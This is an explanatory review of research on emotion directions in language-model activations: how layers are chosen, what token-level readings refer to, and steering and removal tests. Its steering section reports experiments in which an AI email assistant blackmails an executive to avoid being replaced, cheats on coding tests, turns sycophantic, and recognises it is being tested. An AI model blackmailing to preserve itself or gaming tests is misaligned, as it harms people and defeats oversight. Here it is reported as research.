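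Venkatesh's result would make choosing a layer even harder. If bad news has its main effect in about the first quarter of a model and good news past the middle, no single layer suits both. His scoring already gave reason to doubt the early peak for bad news, and his follow-up test gives another. He computed a direction at each peak and added it to the activations for 50 neutral prompts. The good-news direction made the likely replies more positive for 92 to 100% of the prompts, depending on the model. The bad-news direction gave a strongly inverted response in the Llama model and weaker, flatter responses in the two Qwen models. So there is little evidence that the early layers contain a usable axis for negative emotion.

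### How an axis can turn while the map keeps its shape

Suppose three emotions have these average activations at two layers of a model:

| Emotion | Layer 10 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | (2, 0, 1) | (0, 2, 1) |
| Sadness | (−2, 0, 1) | (0, −2, 1) |
| Anger | (−1, 0, −2) | (0, −1, −2) |

Between layers 10 and 20, the model moves the first entry into the second place. Every distance and cosine between emotions stays the same, so the two geometries are identical. But the joy–sadness direction turns by a right angle, from (1, 0, 0) at layer 10 to (0, 1, 0) at layer 20. A tool that applied the layer-10 direction at layer 20 would give joy, sadness and anger all a score of zero.

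Real models are less extreme, since each layer adds to the residual stream and earlier contributions persist unless later layers cancel them. Still, how similarly two layers arrange the emotions and how closely their directions agree are separate measurements, and *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* reports both. It measures the first with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which ignores rotation and equals 1 when the arrangements match. In Gemma-4-E4B, CKA was at least 0.73 between any two layers, with no sudden change near layer 17. But when the model read Gemma's stories, the valence directions at adjacent layers had cosines of at most 0.55 in absolute value.

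In Apertus, the geometry itself changed across layers. It was nearly identical in layers 2 to 11, changed gradually through layers 12 to 21, and settled into a second stable form in layers 22 to 31. The valence correlation rose toward the end of this transition, but the valence directions did not agree well even among the later layers, where the correlation was high. With Apertus's own stories, the absolute cosine between any two layers' valence directions never exceeded 0.49, and the researchers suggest that these directions may be mostly noise.

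Some of the disagreement could come from the method because, as with arousal, principal components that explain similar shares of the variation can swap order. Suppose valence explains 30% of the variation at one layer and another contrast, such as whether an emotion is directed at another person, explains 28%. If the two figures swap at the next layer, the first component's correlation with valence falls sharply, even though the emotions have hardly moved. This would fit Gemma's drop from 0.83 to 0.14 in a single layer while the geometry stayed similar. Checking the later components, or fitting an axis to the valence ratings at each layer, would show whether valence had weakened or only moved to another component.

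A researcher who wants to know whether an axis changes direction between layers should compare joy-minus-sadness directions, because they measure the same contrast at every layer. The first principal component may measure valence at one layer and something else at the next.

### A sweep through 46 layers

Hollowell repeated his analysis at every layer of the base version of Gemma 2 27B, recomputing the vectors and principal components each time. The table gives averages for groups of layers. The arousal figures for layers before 27 ignore the sign of the correlation.

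| Layers | Similarity of geometry to layer 31 | Nearest neighbors shared with layer 31, out of 10 | Valence correlation | Arousal correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 0.887 | 6.93 | 0.465 | 0.229 |
| 12–21 | 0.898 | 7.09 | 0.476 | 0.245 |
| 22–26 | 0.978 | 8.82 | 0.685 | 0.272 |
| 27–34 | 0.999 | 9.76 | 0.735 | 0.646 |
| 35–40 | 0.998 | 9.55 | 0.735 | 0.729 |
| 41–45 | 0.949 | 8.47 | 0.648 | 0.646 |

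The geometry of the emotion directions changes most across layers 22 to 26, though the change is fairly mild. Before these layers, about seven of an emotion's ten nearest neighbors are already the same as at layer 31. The geometry is almost constant from layer 27 to layer 34, so in this model choosing layer 31 made little difference to which emotions lie close together.

The importance of valence changes more across layers than one would expect from the similarity figures. The first component accounts for 43% of the variation among the emotion vectors at layer 10, about 27% at layers 27 to 34 and about 42% at the last layer. At layer 10, a one-axis plot would therefore capture more of the variation than at layers 27 to 34, even though its axis follows human ratings less closely.

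Arousal is the clearest case where a plot from one layer would mislead. Hollowell used the same convention at every layer to set the second component's arbitrary sign, but the component's correlation with arousal still changed sign. It was −0.28 at layer 10, +0.47 at layer 17 and −0.41 at layer 26. It stayed positive from layer 27 onward and peaked at 0.74 at layer 38. A tool that labelled the second component "arousal" at every layer would show arousal reversed at some of them.

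Much of the change around layer 27 comes from arousal moving between components. At layer 26, arousal lay mostly on the third component. The second and third components together had a correlation of 0.71 with the arousal ratings at that layer and 0.81 by layer 40, so the information about arousal increased only gradually. The correlation for the second component alone, however, jumped from −0.41 to a stable positive value.

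Hollowell suggests that his sweep bears on the unstable valence directions reported in the ETH Zurich study, but his main measures can't show whether valence keeps the same direction across layers. The similarity of cosines and the list of nearest neighbors both stay the same if the whole set of vectors rotates, as in the example with joy, sadness and anger. Recomputing the principal components at each layer shows that valence can be recovered there, but doesn't show that its direction is unchanged. He tried to find the depth at which each emotion's direction stops turning, but changes in the last few layers dominated the results. It is therefore still unknown whether a valence axis from layer 27 would work at layer 34, even though the geometries agree at 0.999.

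The last few layers need particular caution. In Gemma 2 27B, activation length stops growing and drops by about 4,100 between layers 42 and 43. Hollowell treats the geometry from layer 42 onward as not comparable with that at layer 31. He later compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of this model. The disagreement between their geometries, measured as one minus the correlation, was 0.006 at layer 43 and 0.176 at layer 45. A study that used only the final layer would have greatly overstated the effect of instruction tuning on the emotion map.

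Tuning also affected the readings differently at different depths. For each layer, Hollowell calculated how much tuning raised or lowered the average reading of each emotion on neutral dialogues. At all three model sizes, the pattern of changes was fairly similar among the early layers and among the late layers, with average correlations of 0.53 to 0.65, but correlations between early and late layers were near zero. A claim that tuning raised a model's anxiety readings could therefore be true at one depth and false at another.

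### Choosing a layer in advance

Trying every layer and reporting the best result overstates how well an axis works. If an axis had no relation to arousal, and a researcher correlated its values for 171 emotions with human arousal ratings at 40 independent layers, the largest correlation would exceed 0.18 in absolute value about half the time. Neighboring layers give similar results, so the actual probability is somewhat lower. Even so, Gemma-4-E4B's best arousal correlation on the Apertus stories, 0.20 at layer 40, is weak evidence that the model represents arousal.

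The AI Mood Ring uses the layer where each emotion's vector is longest. This rule avoids choosing a layer by looking at the final result, but it would probably pick a poor layer in Gemma 2 27B. Hollowell found that the average length of that model's emotion vectors was greatest at the last layer, where the geometry is least comparable with that of the stable middle-to-late layers.

Khan and colleagues used a better rule for their two Qwen2.5 models. They scored each layer by how well its directions identified seven emotions in two collections, held-out GoEmotions comments and EmpatheticDialogues. For each emotion, they averaged the AUROC over the layer and its two neighbors. They then took the mean over the seven emotions, A, and the 25th percentile, Q, which reflects the emotions that the directions identify less well. The score for a layer is:

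S = 0.7 × min(A₁, A₂) + 0.3 × min(Q₁, Q₂)

The subscripts stand for the two collections, so each term uses the worse of the two results. For example, a layer with a mean of 0.92 and a 25th percentile of 0.88 on GoEmotions, but only 0.74 and 0.66 on the dialogues, scores 0.7 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.66 = 0.716. Another layer with 0.87 and 0.82 on GoEmotions and 0.81 and 0.76 on the dialogues scores 0.795. The rule selects the second layer, although the first does better on the kind of text the directions came from.

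Averaging each layer's score with those of its neighbors guards against isolated peaks. With the Apertus stories as input, Gemma-4-E4B's highest valence correlation was 0.79 at layer 13, but the correlation at layer 12 was only 0.06. Averaged over three layers, layer 13 scores 0.51 and layer 14 scores 0.74, so averaging would move the choice to layer 14, whose neighbors give similar results.

The rule gave layer 14 for the smaller Qwen model and layer 18 for the larger one, without using sentiment labels or sentiment accuracy. Khan and colleagues kept these layers for all their later tests, including those that removed the emotion directions. The average AUROC on GoEmotions at these layers was 0.876 for the smaller model and 0.896 for the larger one. Khan and colleagues treat these figures as descriptive only, because the same data had helped to choose the layers.

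Their rule finds layers that are good at detecting emotion in whole texts, because it averages the activations over all the tokens. For a display that colours single tokens, the selection texts should also include pairs like those of Sofroniew and colleagues, where a "not" or a changed dose alters the emotion. Otherwise an early layer that mostly follows the words could score well. With that addition, a researcher could proceed as follows:

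1. Divide the texts into three sets, one for computing the directions, one for choosing the layer and one for the final test. Take the selection texts from at least two different sources.
2. Recompute the direction, the neutral components, the zero point and the unit at every layer. Removing neutral components raised the average AUROC across all layers from 0.616 to 0.883 in Khan and colleagues' smaller model, so it matters that this step fits the layer.
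3. Score every layer with the smoothed rule and record the choice before running the final test.
4. Set a band around the chosen layer in advance, for example a tenth of the model's depth on either side. Run the final test at each layer in the band, using that layer's own direction, and report the lowest, middle and highest results.
5. Measure the cosine between the directions at different layers in the band. Compute the two directions from separate halves of the stories, so that quirks of particular stories can't make them agree, and correct the cosine for noise using the split-half method.

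If the corrected cosines are close to 1, a single axis can serve for the whole band. If they are low, each layer needs its own axis, and a tool should not apply one layer's direction to another. Either way, the final test may give good results at every layer, because step 4 refits the direction each time.

Reporting a band of layers also makes comparisons between models less sensitive to the choice of a single layer. In Hollowell's study of six Gemma 2 models, two-thirds of the way through the 2-billion-parameter model was layer 17.33, which he rounded to 17. In the base version of that model, the arousal correlation was 0.499 at layer 17 and 0.656 at layer 18. With the layer 17 value, the correlation rises by 0.168 from the smallest base model to the largest, which looks like an effect of size, but with the layer 18 value it rises by only 0.012. Hollowell therefore proposes scoring arousal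 over a band of layers in future comparisons.

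## What a reading at one token refers to

Even with a good direction and a well-chosen layer, a high sadness reading doesn't identify whose sadness it describes. Suppose a user writes, "I finally finished my novel! In the last scene, the widow weeps at the grave." A high reading at "grave" has several possible explanations, and each would lead us to expect a different pattern of readings at other tokens.

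| What the reading might describe | Where else it should be high |
|---|---|
| The current word | Wherever "grave" appears, whatever the sentence means |
| A character | Where the text mentions the widow again |
| The user | Across the rest of the user's message (unlikely here, since the user is pleased) |
| The assistant's coming reply | Just before the reply and during it |
| A lasting state of the model | At every later token, including unrelated ones |

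The dosage and negation tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are evidence against the first explanation, at least in later layers. Other experiments on the same model help distinguish between the remaining explanations.

### The user's message and the coming reply

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight user messages that each call for a reply with a different emotion from the user's. One user has put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency, and another complains that the last response was a waste of time. For each message, they compared the emotion readings at the punctuation near its end with those at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The correlation between the two sets was only 0.11. The "loving" reading rose at the colon in all eight cases, whatever the user's mood.

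The colon is the same character in every prompt, so any differences in its readings must come from the context. The researchers had the model write the first 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the readings over them. Readings at the colon had a correlation of 0.87 with these averages and accounted for about 76% of their variation. Readings at the user's punctuation had a correlation of 0.59 and accounted for about 35%. In Claude, then, an emotion reading at the colon mostly concerns the upcoming reply.

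The exact figures deserve less weight. The researchers chose messages where the two emotions would differ, so the correlation between readings at the user's punctuation and at the colon is probably higher in ordinary conversations. They also measured the reply's emotion with the same vectors, which shows that the readings carry over into the reply, but not that a person would notice the emotion in its text. The three correlations probably don't come from exactly the same set of readings. If they did, the readings at the user's punctuation and the colon together would predict the reply's readings almost perfectly, which is implausible for real data.

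When a dot on an emotion map jumps at the start of a reply, the jump may reflect only a change in whose emotion the dot represents. In one transcript, a user is excited to be talking to an AI and the assistant answers warmly. The "happy" reading is high in both messages, but the "calm" reading is near zero in the user's message and rises at the colon before the reply. A plot of calmness would show a sudden shift there, although the model has only moved from reading an excited person's words to writing a composed reply.

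The choice of token also affects tests of the vectors. Hollowell took the readings for his 12 emotional scenarios at the user's last token, which he notes was the weaker position in Claude too. This may partly explain why the expected emotion never came first in his raw readings. He suggests repeating the test at the colon after "Assistant", which works even in a model not trained as an assistant.

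### Characters in the text

Claude's emotion readings are also tied to particular people. In the scenarios about two people with different emotions, when the text mentioned one of them again, the reading for that person's emotion rose and the reading for the other's stayed low. If a story has a calm friend and a panicking brother, the readings should therefore switch between calm and panic as the text refers to each, and their average would describe neither person.

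It is easy to attribute an emotion to the wrong character. In one safety test, Claude plays an email assistant called Alex. The "desperate" reading first rises sharply on an email in which an executive begs a colleague to keep his affair secret. It is high again when Alex reasons about the executive's plan to restrict its access and about using the affair as leverage. Someone who saw only the average for the whole transcript couldn't tell the executive's panic from the assistant's response to its own situation.

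Mix-ups of this kind may be common. Sofroniew and colleagues examined the transcripts from the model's training tasks with the highest emotion readings. Most of the high readings came from text where the task called for emotion, such as playing a character, or from prompt material the model was only reading. A minority looked like the assistant's own response, such as a high "panicked" reading when the numbers in a document didn't add up.

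### The present speaker and the other speaker

A model might represent the user's emotions and the assistant's emotions along different directions. To test this, Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, giving each speaker a randomly chosen emotion. For each emotion, they computed four vectors, one for each combination of whose turns they averaged activations over and whose emotion they used to group the dialogues.

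| | Human's turns | Assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped by the human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Grouped by the assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The two present-speaker vectors for an emotion were highly similar, and so were the two other-speaker vectors, but the present-speaker vectors were nearly perpendicular to the other-speaker vectors. Replacing the human and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave similar results. So this method found one direction for the current speaker's anger and another for the anger of the person they are speaking to. It found no direction specific to the assistant, though another method might.

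The usual vectors, computed from stories, are closer to the present-speaker vectors than to those for the other speaker. A low anger reading in the assistant's reply is therefore little evidence about whether the model still represents the user as angry, because the user's anger is represented along a different direction. A tool that tracks both speakers through a conversation would need both sets of vectors. The two sets arrange the emotions in nearly the same way, so their geometry would not show which set a tool was using.

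The other-speaker vectors are harder to interpret because they seem to include the present speaker's reaction. The vector for an angry partner is most similar to the present-speaker vectors for "sorry" (cosine 0.36), "guilty" (0.34) and "docile" (0.33), and the vector for a frightened partner is closest to "valiant". High arousal in one speaker tended to go with low arousal in the other (correlation −0.47), while the two speakers' valence was almost uncorrelated (0.07). This could mean that the model represents a calming response to an agitated person. But Claude wrote the dialogues, and it may have followed the random assignments less faithfully when a pair of emotions seemed unnatural. The vectors would then partly reflect the reactions Claude tends to write.

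### The search for a lasting state

Readings from the story-based vectors shift with the text, whereas a person who has just had terrible news usually stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. In one transcript, a user asks how to get young, lower-income players to engage more with a game's chance-based features. The "anger" reading stays high while the assistant considers the harms and falls by the time it asks whether it can help with something else. The story-based vectors may be the wrong tool for finding a lasting state, so Sofroniew and colleagues looked for such a state directly.

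The researchers generated dialogues that began with a description of a character's emotional state. In some, the character expressed the emotion naturally or hid it. In others, the character discussed a neutral topic, wrote a story or talked about other people, so the emotion never came up. They trained a single classifier on activations from the character's turns to identify which of 15 emotions the description had assigned, then tested it on a held-out 10% of the data, where random guessing would be 6.7% accurate.

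| What the character does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides the emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story | 76.0% |
| Discusses other people | 82.6% |

The researchers concluded that the classifier had probably learned peculiarities of the generated dialogues rather than a lasting state, even though it did well when the character never expressed the emotion. When they ran it on a large collection of natural documents, its activations were very low overall, and the passages with the strongest activations had little discernible emotional content.

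The table is consistent with that explanation. The held-out dialogues came from the same prompts as the training dialogues, so any habit of the writer would appear in both and help the classifier. A model writing a story on behalf of a grieving character may produce sadder plots, and a classifier could detect this even if the model kept no lasting representation of grief. Accuracy was lowest for neutral topics, which presumably give the emotion the fewest ways to affect the words. Even there it was almost six times chance, so some information about the description did reach later tokens.

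The check on natural documents isn't conclusive either. A direction that tracked unexpressed emotion should sometimes activate strongly on plain sentences, so its top passages could lack emotional content even if it worked. The low activations are stronger evidence of failure, because natural documents contain plenty of openly expressed emotion, which the classifier should also have detected.

Sofroniew and colleagues therefore leave open whether a lasting state exists. The model might represent one in a way that a linear classifier can't read reliably. Or it might not hold the state in each token's activation, because attention heads can look up the earlier text whenever it matters. An assistant that seems sad throughout a conversation could be retrieving the sad news again at each step. In either case, a neutral reading at one token is poor evidence that the sadness has gone, since the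 reading may turn sad again at the next relevant word.

The same project found a related direction that could easily be mistaken for a hidden feeling. The researchers generated dialogues in which a character had one emotion and displayed another, with 100 examples for each of 210 pairs of emotions, and computed vectors for the emotion the character did not show. In natural text, the vector for unshown anger was high when people said things like "I am not angry" in situations where they might well be. It had very low cosine similarity to the ordinary anger vector. When users insulted the model, the unshown-anger vector was high during the model's calm replies, but the ordinary anger vector was not.

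The researchers call these "emotion deflection" vectors and interpret them as representing an emotion that the situation implies but the speaker doesn't express. This interpretation fits most of the examples, but the vectors were also high on some strongly positive prompts, which the researchers could not explain. An ordinary anger axis would not capture this unexpressed emotion.

### How long the user's emotion stays detectable

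Evidence from smaller models might seem to contradict the failed search. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) had Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B reply to Reddit-style messages that were either neutral or expressed one of six emotions. They trained a small neural network to identify the category of the user's message from one activation in the reply and its position. The network could still detect the original emotion hundreds of tokens into the reply. Anger and fear stayed detectable the longest, much longer than joy and surprise.

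A detectable trace of the user's emotion is different from a lasting emotional state in the model. When Qwen3-4B answered angry messages without a system prompt, another model judged only 18% of its replies to be angry. The trace must therefore mostly reflect the user's anger or what the reply says about it. Advice on coping with a phobia is recognisable as an answer to a frightened person even 300 tokens in, so the network may have detected only the reply's subject and tone. Comparison with a classifier given only the reply's text would show how much the activations add, but Zhang and Zhong do not report one.

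The network was also more flexible than a projection onto a direction and could use different cues at different positions, so its success doesn't mean that a fixed anger axis would stay high for hundreds of tokens. Another weakness is that a Qwen model, not people, supplied the labels. The paper's own example of a sad message is "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!"

### Which tokens have the highest readings

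Displays that colour individual tokens imply that the brightest one is where the emotion is. Hollowell tested this in Gemma 2 27B with 47,274 documents, about 25.1 million tokens of public text and chat logs. For each of his 171 emotion vectors, he found the token with the highest reading at layer 31. For 90 of them, or 52.6%, it was a token with no emotional meaning of its own:

| Type of token | Number of emotion vectors |
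|---|---|
| Numeral | 36 |
| Punctuation or symbol | 23 |
| Whitespace | 20 |
| Function word | 11 |

This is a minimum, because he did not judge whether the other 81 tokens, all content words, were related to the emotion. A patent for a combustion engine was among the top passages for both "desperate" and "surprised".

Part of the problem is common to all directions in this model. Hollowell ran 200 random directions through the same procedure, and 66.0% of their peaks fell on such tokens, compared with 51.5% for the emotion vectors. The emotion vectors therefore favor meaningful words moderately more than random directions do.

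He also checked whether the highest reading falls on the name of the emotion when the document contains it. Among the 3,420 top documents (20 for each vector), 148 contained the word, and the highest reading fell on it in only nine of them, or 6.1%. That is still far more often than a randomly chosen token would match, since the documents average about 530 tokens. There is little reason to expect a match every time, because the vectors are averages over stories that avoid naming the emotion. They therefore capture what emotional passages have in common more than the word's own effect on an activation.

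One of the chat collections replaces people's names with labels such as "NAME_1", and the peak often falls on the digit, which explains the numerals. The 36 emotions with numeral peaks mostly concern how people see or treat each other, including embarrassment, humiliation and gratitude. The unusual labels alone could cause these peaks. But the digit also stands where a name would be, and Claude's readings rise when the text mentions a person again, so the model may be storing the person's emotion at that position.

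Punctuation could have a similar role. In the earlier work on film reviews, removing the sentiment component only at commas substantially reduced Pythia's accuracy, which suggests that models can summarize a passage at tokens that mean little by themselves. Hollowell proposes removing the emotion directions only at such tokens in Gemma, to see whether readings elsewhere in the passage get worse. Until someone does this, we can't tell whether a strong emotion reading at a comma is noise or a summary of the clause before it.

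The token with the highest reading is even less useful for telling similar emotions apart. Eight of the ten vectors in the joy family peaked on the same digit in the same document. The 320 top passages for 16 fear-related vectors contained only 72 distinct peaks, and Hollowell describes the whole family as behaving like "a single racing-heart detector" at these extremes. A display that coloured one token "frightened" and another "scared" would show a distinction that the peaks don't support.

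Passage-level readings are less affected by these problems. Every vector's average on its own stories was at least 1.01 standard deviations above its average on the natural documents, and Hollowell found that the top passages usually fit the emotion even when the peak token did not. The agreement between the vectors' geometry and their readings on natural text also depended little on extreme values, falling only from 0.907 to 0.894 when he excluded every token where any emotion was in its top 1%. However, the vectors came from those same stories, and he judged the passages qualitatively, so the passage-level evidence is less precise than the counts of peak tokens.

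Averaging readings over many tokens makes it easier to tell a sad passage from a neutral one. Suppose that a sad passage raises every token's reading by 1, while differences between individual tokens have a standard deviation of 3. One token from a sad passage would then score above one from a neutral passage only 59% of the time. If we average 50 tokens from each, and these differences are independent, the sad passage would score higher 95% of the time. Neighboring tokens are not independent, so the real gain would be smaller, but coloring whole sentences or paragraphs should still be more reliable than coloring words.

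These counts come from a base model processing natural text, while the tests of users, characters and replies used Claude. Hollowell notes that nobody has yet replicated Claude's token-level results in Gemma. A reading at the "Assistant" colon may therefore be more informative in a trained assistant than his results for arbitrary tokens suggest.

### Readings that reverse during a conversation

All of this assumes that the direction keeps its meaning from the first message to the last. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption for factuality and ethics, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and had the model read each question with each answer. They recorded the activation at "Yes" or "No" and trained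 a linear classifier to score the correct answer higher. Then they put a conversation before the questions and applied the same classifier.

The main measure is a margin, the score of the correct answer minus the score of the wrong one, summed over the questions. Suppose that with no conversation before a question, the correct answer scores +3 and the wrong answer scores −3, so the margin for that question is 6. If the correct answer scores −1 and the wrong answer +2 after a conversation, the margin is −3, and the direction now ranks the wrong answer as more factual.

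A three-turn exchange about "opposite day", in which the user asks for the opposite of every real answer, reversed both the factuality and the ethics readings. This might only mean that the classifier had learned which answer the model was supposed to give. So for the later tests, the researchers retrained the factuality classifier with opposite-day examples included, to find a direction that stays correct under that instruction.

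The improved direction still reversed in two longer conversations, one in which the model discusses its own consciousness and another in which it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. After each conversation, the margin became negative for questions on that topic but stayed mostly stable for general facts. The model's answers changed in the same way. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to zero, but on general facts it fell only from 99% to 95%.

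If the direction had lost its meaning altogether, its readings for general facts should have failed too, but they stayed stable. It seems more likely that the model was representing what counts as true for the role it was playing, which is the explanation Lampinen and colleagues favor. When the model read an argument between two AIs about whether they are conscious, its readings switched back and forth with the speaker. Science fiction stories that were clearly fiction had much less effect. Whether Gemma had written the conversation or was reading a script from elsewhere made little difference.

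The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, and the 4-billion model showed little change. The researchers could not tell whether this was due to size itself or to the smallest model's weaker grasp of long conversations. Qwen3 14B showed the opposite-day reversal, but its answers to the harder questions were too unreliable for the other tests. The evidence for reversal in natural conversation therefore comes from one model family and a few conversations that the researchers chose as likely to produce it.

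In the consciousness conversation, the scores of correct and incorrect answers both moved somewhat toward "nonfactual". The margin cancels this shift because it subtracts one score from the other, but on a coordinate with a fixed zero, every statement would appear to have become less factual. A sadness axis with the same problem would make all text look sadder as a conversation went on.

Lampinen and colleagues did not test emotion directions. Role-play might affect these less, because changing which answers count as true need not change what sadness is. But the present-speaker vectors depend on who is talking, so roles should affect them at least somewhat. To test this, a researcher could place the same short joyful, sad and neutral passages after many different conversations, then check whether the order, zero point and spacing of their readings stay the same.

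The closest evidence is a transcript of Claude working on a long programming task. The "desperate" reading rises, and the "happy" reading falls, when the assistant writes that it has used 501,000 tokens and still has work left. The vectors apparently still gave sensible readings that late in the session. But the researchers found this example by looking for transcripts with high readings, and there is no matching text from early in the session to compare it with.

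## Whether the model uses the direction: steering and removal

To find out whether a model uses an emotion direction, researchers change activations along it and see how the output changes. *Steering* adds the direction to an activation h:

h′ = h + s‖h‖d

Here d has length one, ‖h‖ is the length of the activation (or the average length at that layer), and s is the strength. At a strength of 0.05, the activation moves by 5% of its length. *Removal* deletes whatever the activation already has along the direction, which sets its reading to zero:

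h′ = h − (h·d)d

Steering shows whether a direction can change what the model does, while removal shows whether the model's ordinary behavior depends on that direction. A model can respond strongly to steering but hardly change after removal, for example if it also encodes the same information along other directions.

Both tests need random directions for comparison, because a large enough change in any direction will disrupt a model. For steering, the researcher can add random directions at the same strength. Matching the size of the change is harder for removal, because it depends on how much of the activation lies along the direction. In a model whose activations have 896 entries, removing one random direction deletes about 0.1% of an activation's squared length, but removing an emotion direction may delete far more.

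Removal also depends on the zero point. In the earlier example where every activation was shifted by 3, joyful texts had an average raw reading of +3.54 and sad texts +0.71. Setting every reading to zero erases the difference between them, but it also leaves every text with a sadder reading than the sad texts' original average. Setting every reading to the overall average, +2.12, would erase the difference without this side effect.

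### Steering Claude's preferences and behavior

Sofroniew and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs of activities from a set of 64 and asked which it preferred. They used its choices to calculate an Elo score for each activity, as in chess ratings. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. The scores correlated with the emotion readings on the activities' words, at 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile".

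They then steered the words of half the activities at a strength of 0.5 and left the other half alone. Steering with "blissful" raised the steered activities' Elo scores by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, these shifts would change an activity's win rate against an equally rated rival from 50% to about 77% and 15%, respectively. Across 35 emotion vectors, a vector's steering effect correlated at 0.85 with the original correlation between its readings and preference.

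The pattern across the 35 vectors is better evidence than either of the two large effects. The researchers added all the vectors at the same strength, so strength can't explain why some raised the scores and others lowered them. But the strength was high, and they added the vectors to the words that described an activity. Steering with "blissful" may have made data formatting look more pleasant, without changing how much the model favors pleasant activities.

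For tests of behavior, they used strengths of 0.1 or less. In one scenario, the email assistant Alex learns that a new system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. They ran this on an earlier version of the model, because the final version recognized the test too often to blackmail anyone. In another test, the model had to write code that sums a list faster than is honestly possible, but it could cheat with a formula that fitted the test cases. These are the rates at a strength of 0.05:

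| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven such coding tasks, raising the steering strength of "desperate" from −0.1 to +0.1 increased cheating from about 5% to about 70%. The same change for "calm" reduced cheating from about 65% to about 10%.

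Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so a position on a joy–sadness axis would be of little use for predicting this risk. Adding "angry" increased blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025 and reduced it beyond that. At 0.1, the assistant told the whole company about the affair, so it no longer had a secret to threaten to reveal. Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the model's reasoning then showed few moral reservations.

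Steering also changed how the model responded to doubtful claims. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users when it should not have. Subtracting them reduced sycophancy but made the replies harsher. In one example, a user believed their paintings predicted the future. Claude politely disagreed without steering, encouraged the belief with "loving" at +0.1, and rejected it more bluntly with "loving" at −0.1. Adding "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also made replies harsher, but had mixed effects on sycophancy.

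Subtracting the "desperate" direction reduced the blackmail rate from 22% to zero, but this doesn't establish that the model's ordinary blackmail depends on that direction. Subtraction shifts every activation by the same amount, even those that had no "desperate" component. This may put the model in a state it never reaches by itself, so the result is not equivalent to a removal test.

### Steering that leaves the text unchanged

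Steering a model along a joy direction during generation makes it write cheerful words, which then become part of the input for its next decision. Those words alone could produce much of the effect.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, computed a valence direction in each of seven open models from first-person passages about states such as contentment and dread. Each model then "visited" each of two zones with meaningless names, such as K7 and M2, six times and described its experience there. They steered the model only during its visits to one zone, then switched the steering off and asked which zone it would continue in.

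More positive steering made the model favor the steered zone. When the researchers ran the same transcripts through the model again without steering, the text still shifted the choice, so part of the effect came from the words. For a stricter test, they had the model write all the descriptions without steering, then steered it only while it reread the visits to one zone. This kept the text identical in every condition, so only the key-value cache differed. The cache stores results from earlier tokens that attention heads use at later ones.

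The choice still shifted with the strength and sign of the steering. The effect was robust in five of the seven models, all except Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. When the researchers also asked which zone the model would avoid and combined the two answers, the valence direction beat the strongest of 24 random directions in all seven models, but in Qwen3-32B this result came entirely from the "avoid" question. In the five models with a robust effect, directions of the same size for unrelated contrasts, such as indoor versus outdoor, had smaller effects than the valence direction.

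To test whether the model remembered feeling good in a zone and wanted to return, Berg and Kaiser rewrote the visits so that a woman called Maya made them. Steering Maya's visits moved the model's own choice about as much as steering its own visits had. The ratio of the two effects was 1.08 in OLMo-2-32B, 1.01 in Qwen2.5-32B and 0.99 in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering also changed the model's predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone, at least as much as it changed the model's own choice.

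The model therefore seems to associate the valence mainly with the zone, as if the zone were a good or bad place. As a small exception, when Maya and the model both visited the zones in the same conversation, the model's choice moved somewhat more after steering during its own visits, and its prediction of Maya's choice moved more after steering during hers. The results for Maya also support the suspicion that "blissful" steering made the activities themselves look better to Claude.

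The same project shows that a direction can exist before the model uses it much. Berg and Kaiser ran fixed transcripts through OLMo-2-32B at four stages of training and found that the valence directions had pairwise cosines close to 1. However, steering hardly affected the choice in the base model. The effect appeared mostly during direct preference optimization, a stage that trains the model on pairs of better and worse replies. A joy reading could look the same in a base model and its finished assistant but predict choices only in the assistant.

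They also gave the finished OLMo model a tool that cleared any steering from its next response, without telling it what the steering did. The model used the tool on about 35% of turns under full negative steering, about 7% under random directions and 4 to 5% under positive steering. It may be acting to escape a negative state. A simpler possibility is that negative steering makes the model more likely to choose any tool with "reset" in its name, as text about something going wrong would. Giving the tool a neutral name would help to separate these explanations.

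### Removal in smaller models

Khan and colleagues used both steering and removal in their two Qwen2.5 models. The classifier labelled tweets with 89 to 91% accuracy from the eight emotion readings, but with only 53 to 54% accuracy from random features. The smaller model's own answers were right for 85.9% of the same tweets, so its activations held sentiment information that its answers didn't reflect.

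The steering direction was the average vector for four positive emotions minus the average for four negative ones. Its effect was how far it shifted the model between answering "positive" and "negative" when added to the text's tokens at strengths of 1 to 5%. After the neutral components were removed, the direction had a larger effect than any of 50 random directions, at every strength, in both models and on both tweets and film reviews. Without that step, its effect never exceeded that of the strongest random direction. A single component accounted for over 99% of the variation in neutral text, so the uncorrected direction probably lay largely along an axis that has little to do with emotion.

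For removal, they deleted everything along the eight emotion vectors at one layer. These vectors add up to zero and so span only seven dimensions, and the researchers compared them with sets of seven random directions. Here are the results for tweets:

| | Smaller model (0.5B) | Larger model (3B) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before removal | 87.2% | 87.5% |
| Accuracy lost, emotion directions | 9.3 points | 9.7 points |
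| Accuracy lost, random directions | 0.8 points | 0.5 points |
| Squared length changed, emotion directions | 4.66% | 8.10% |
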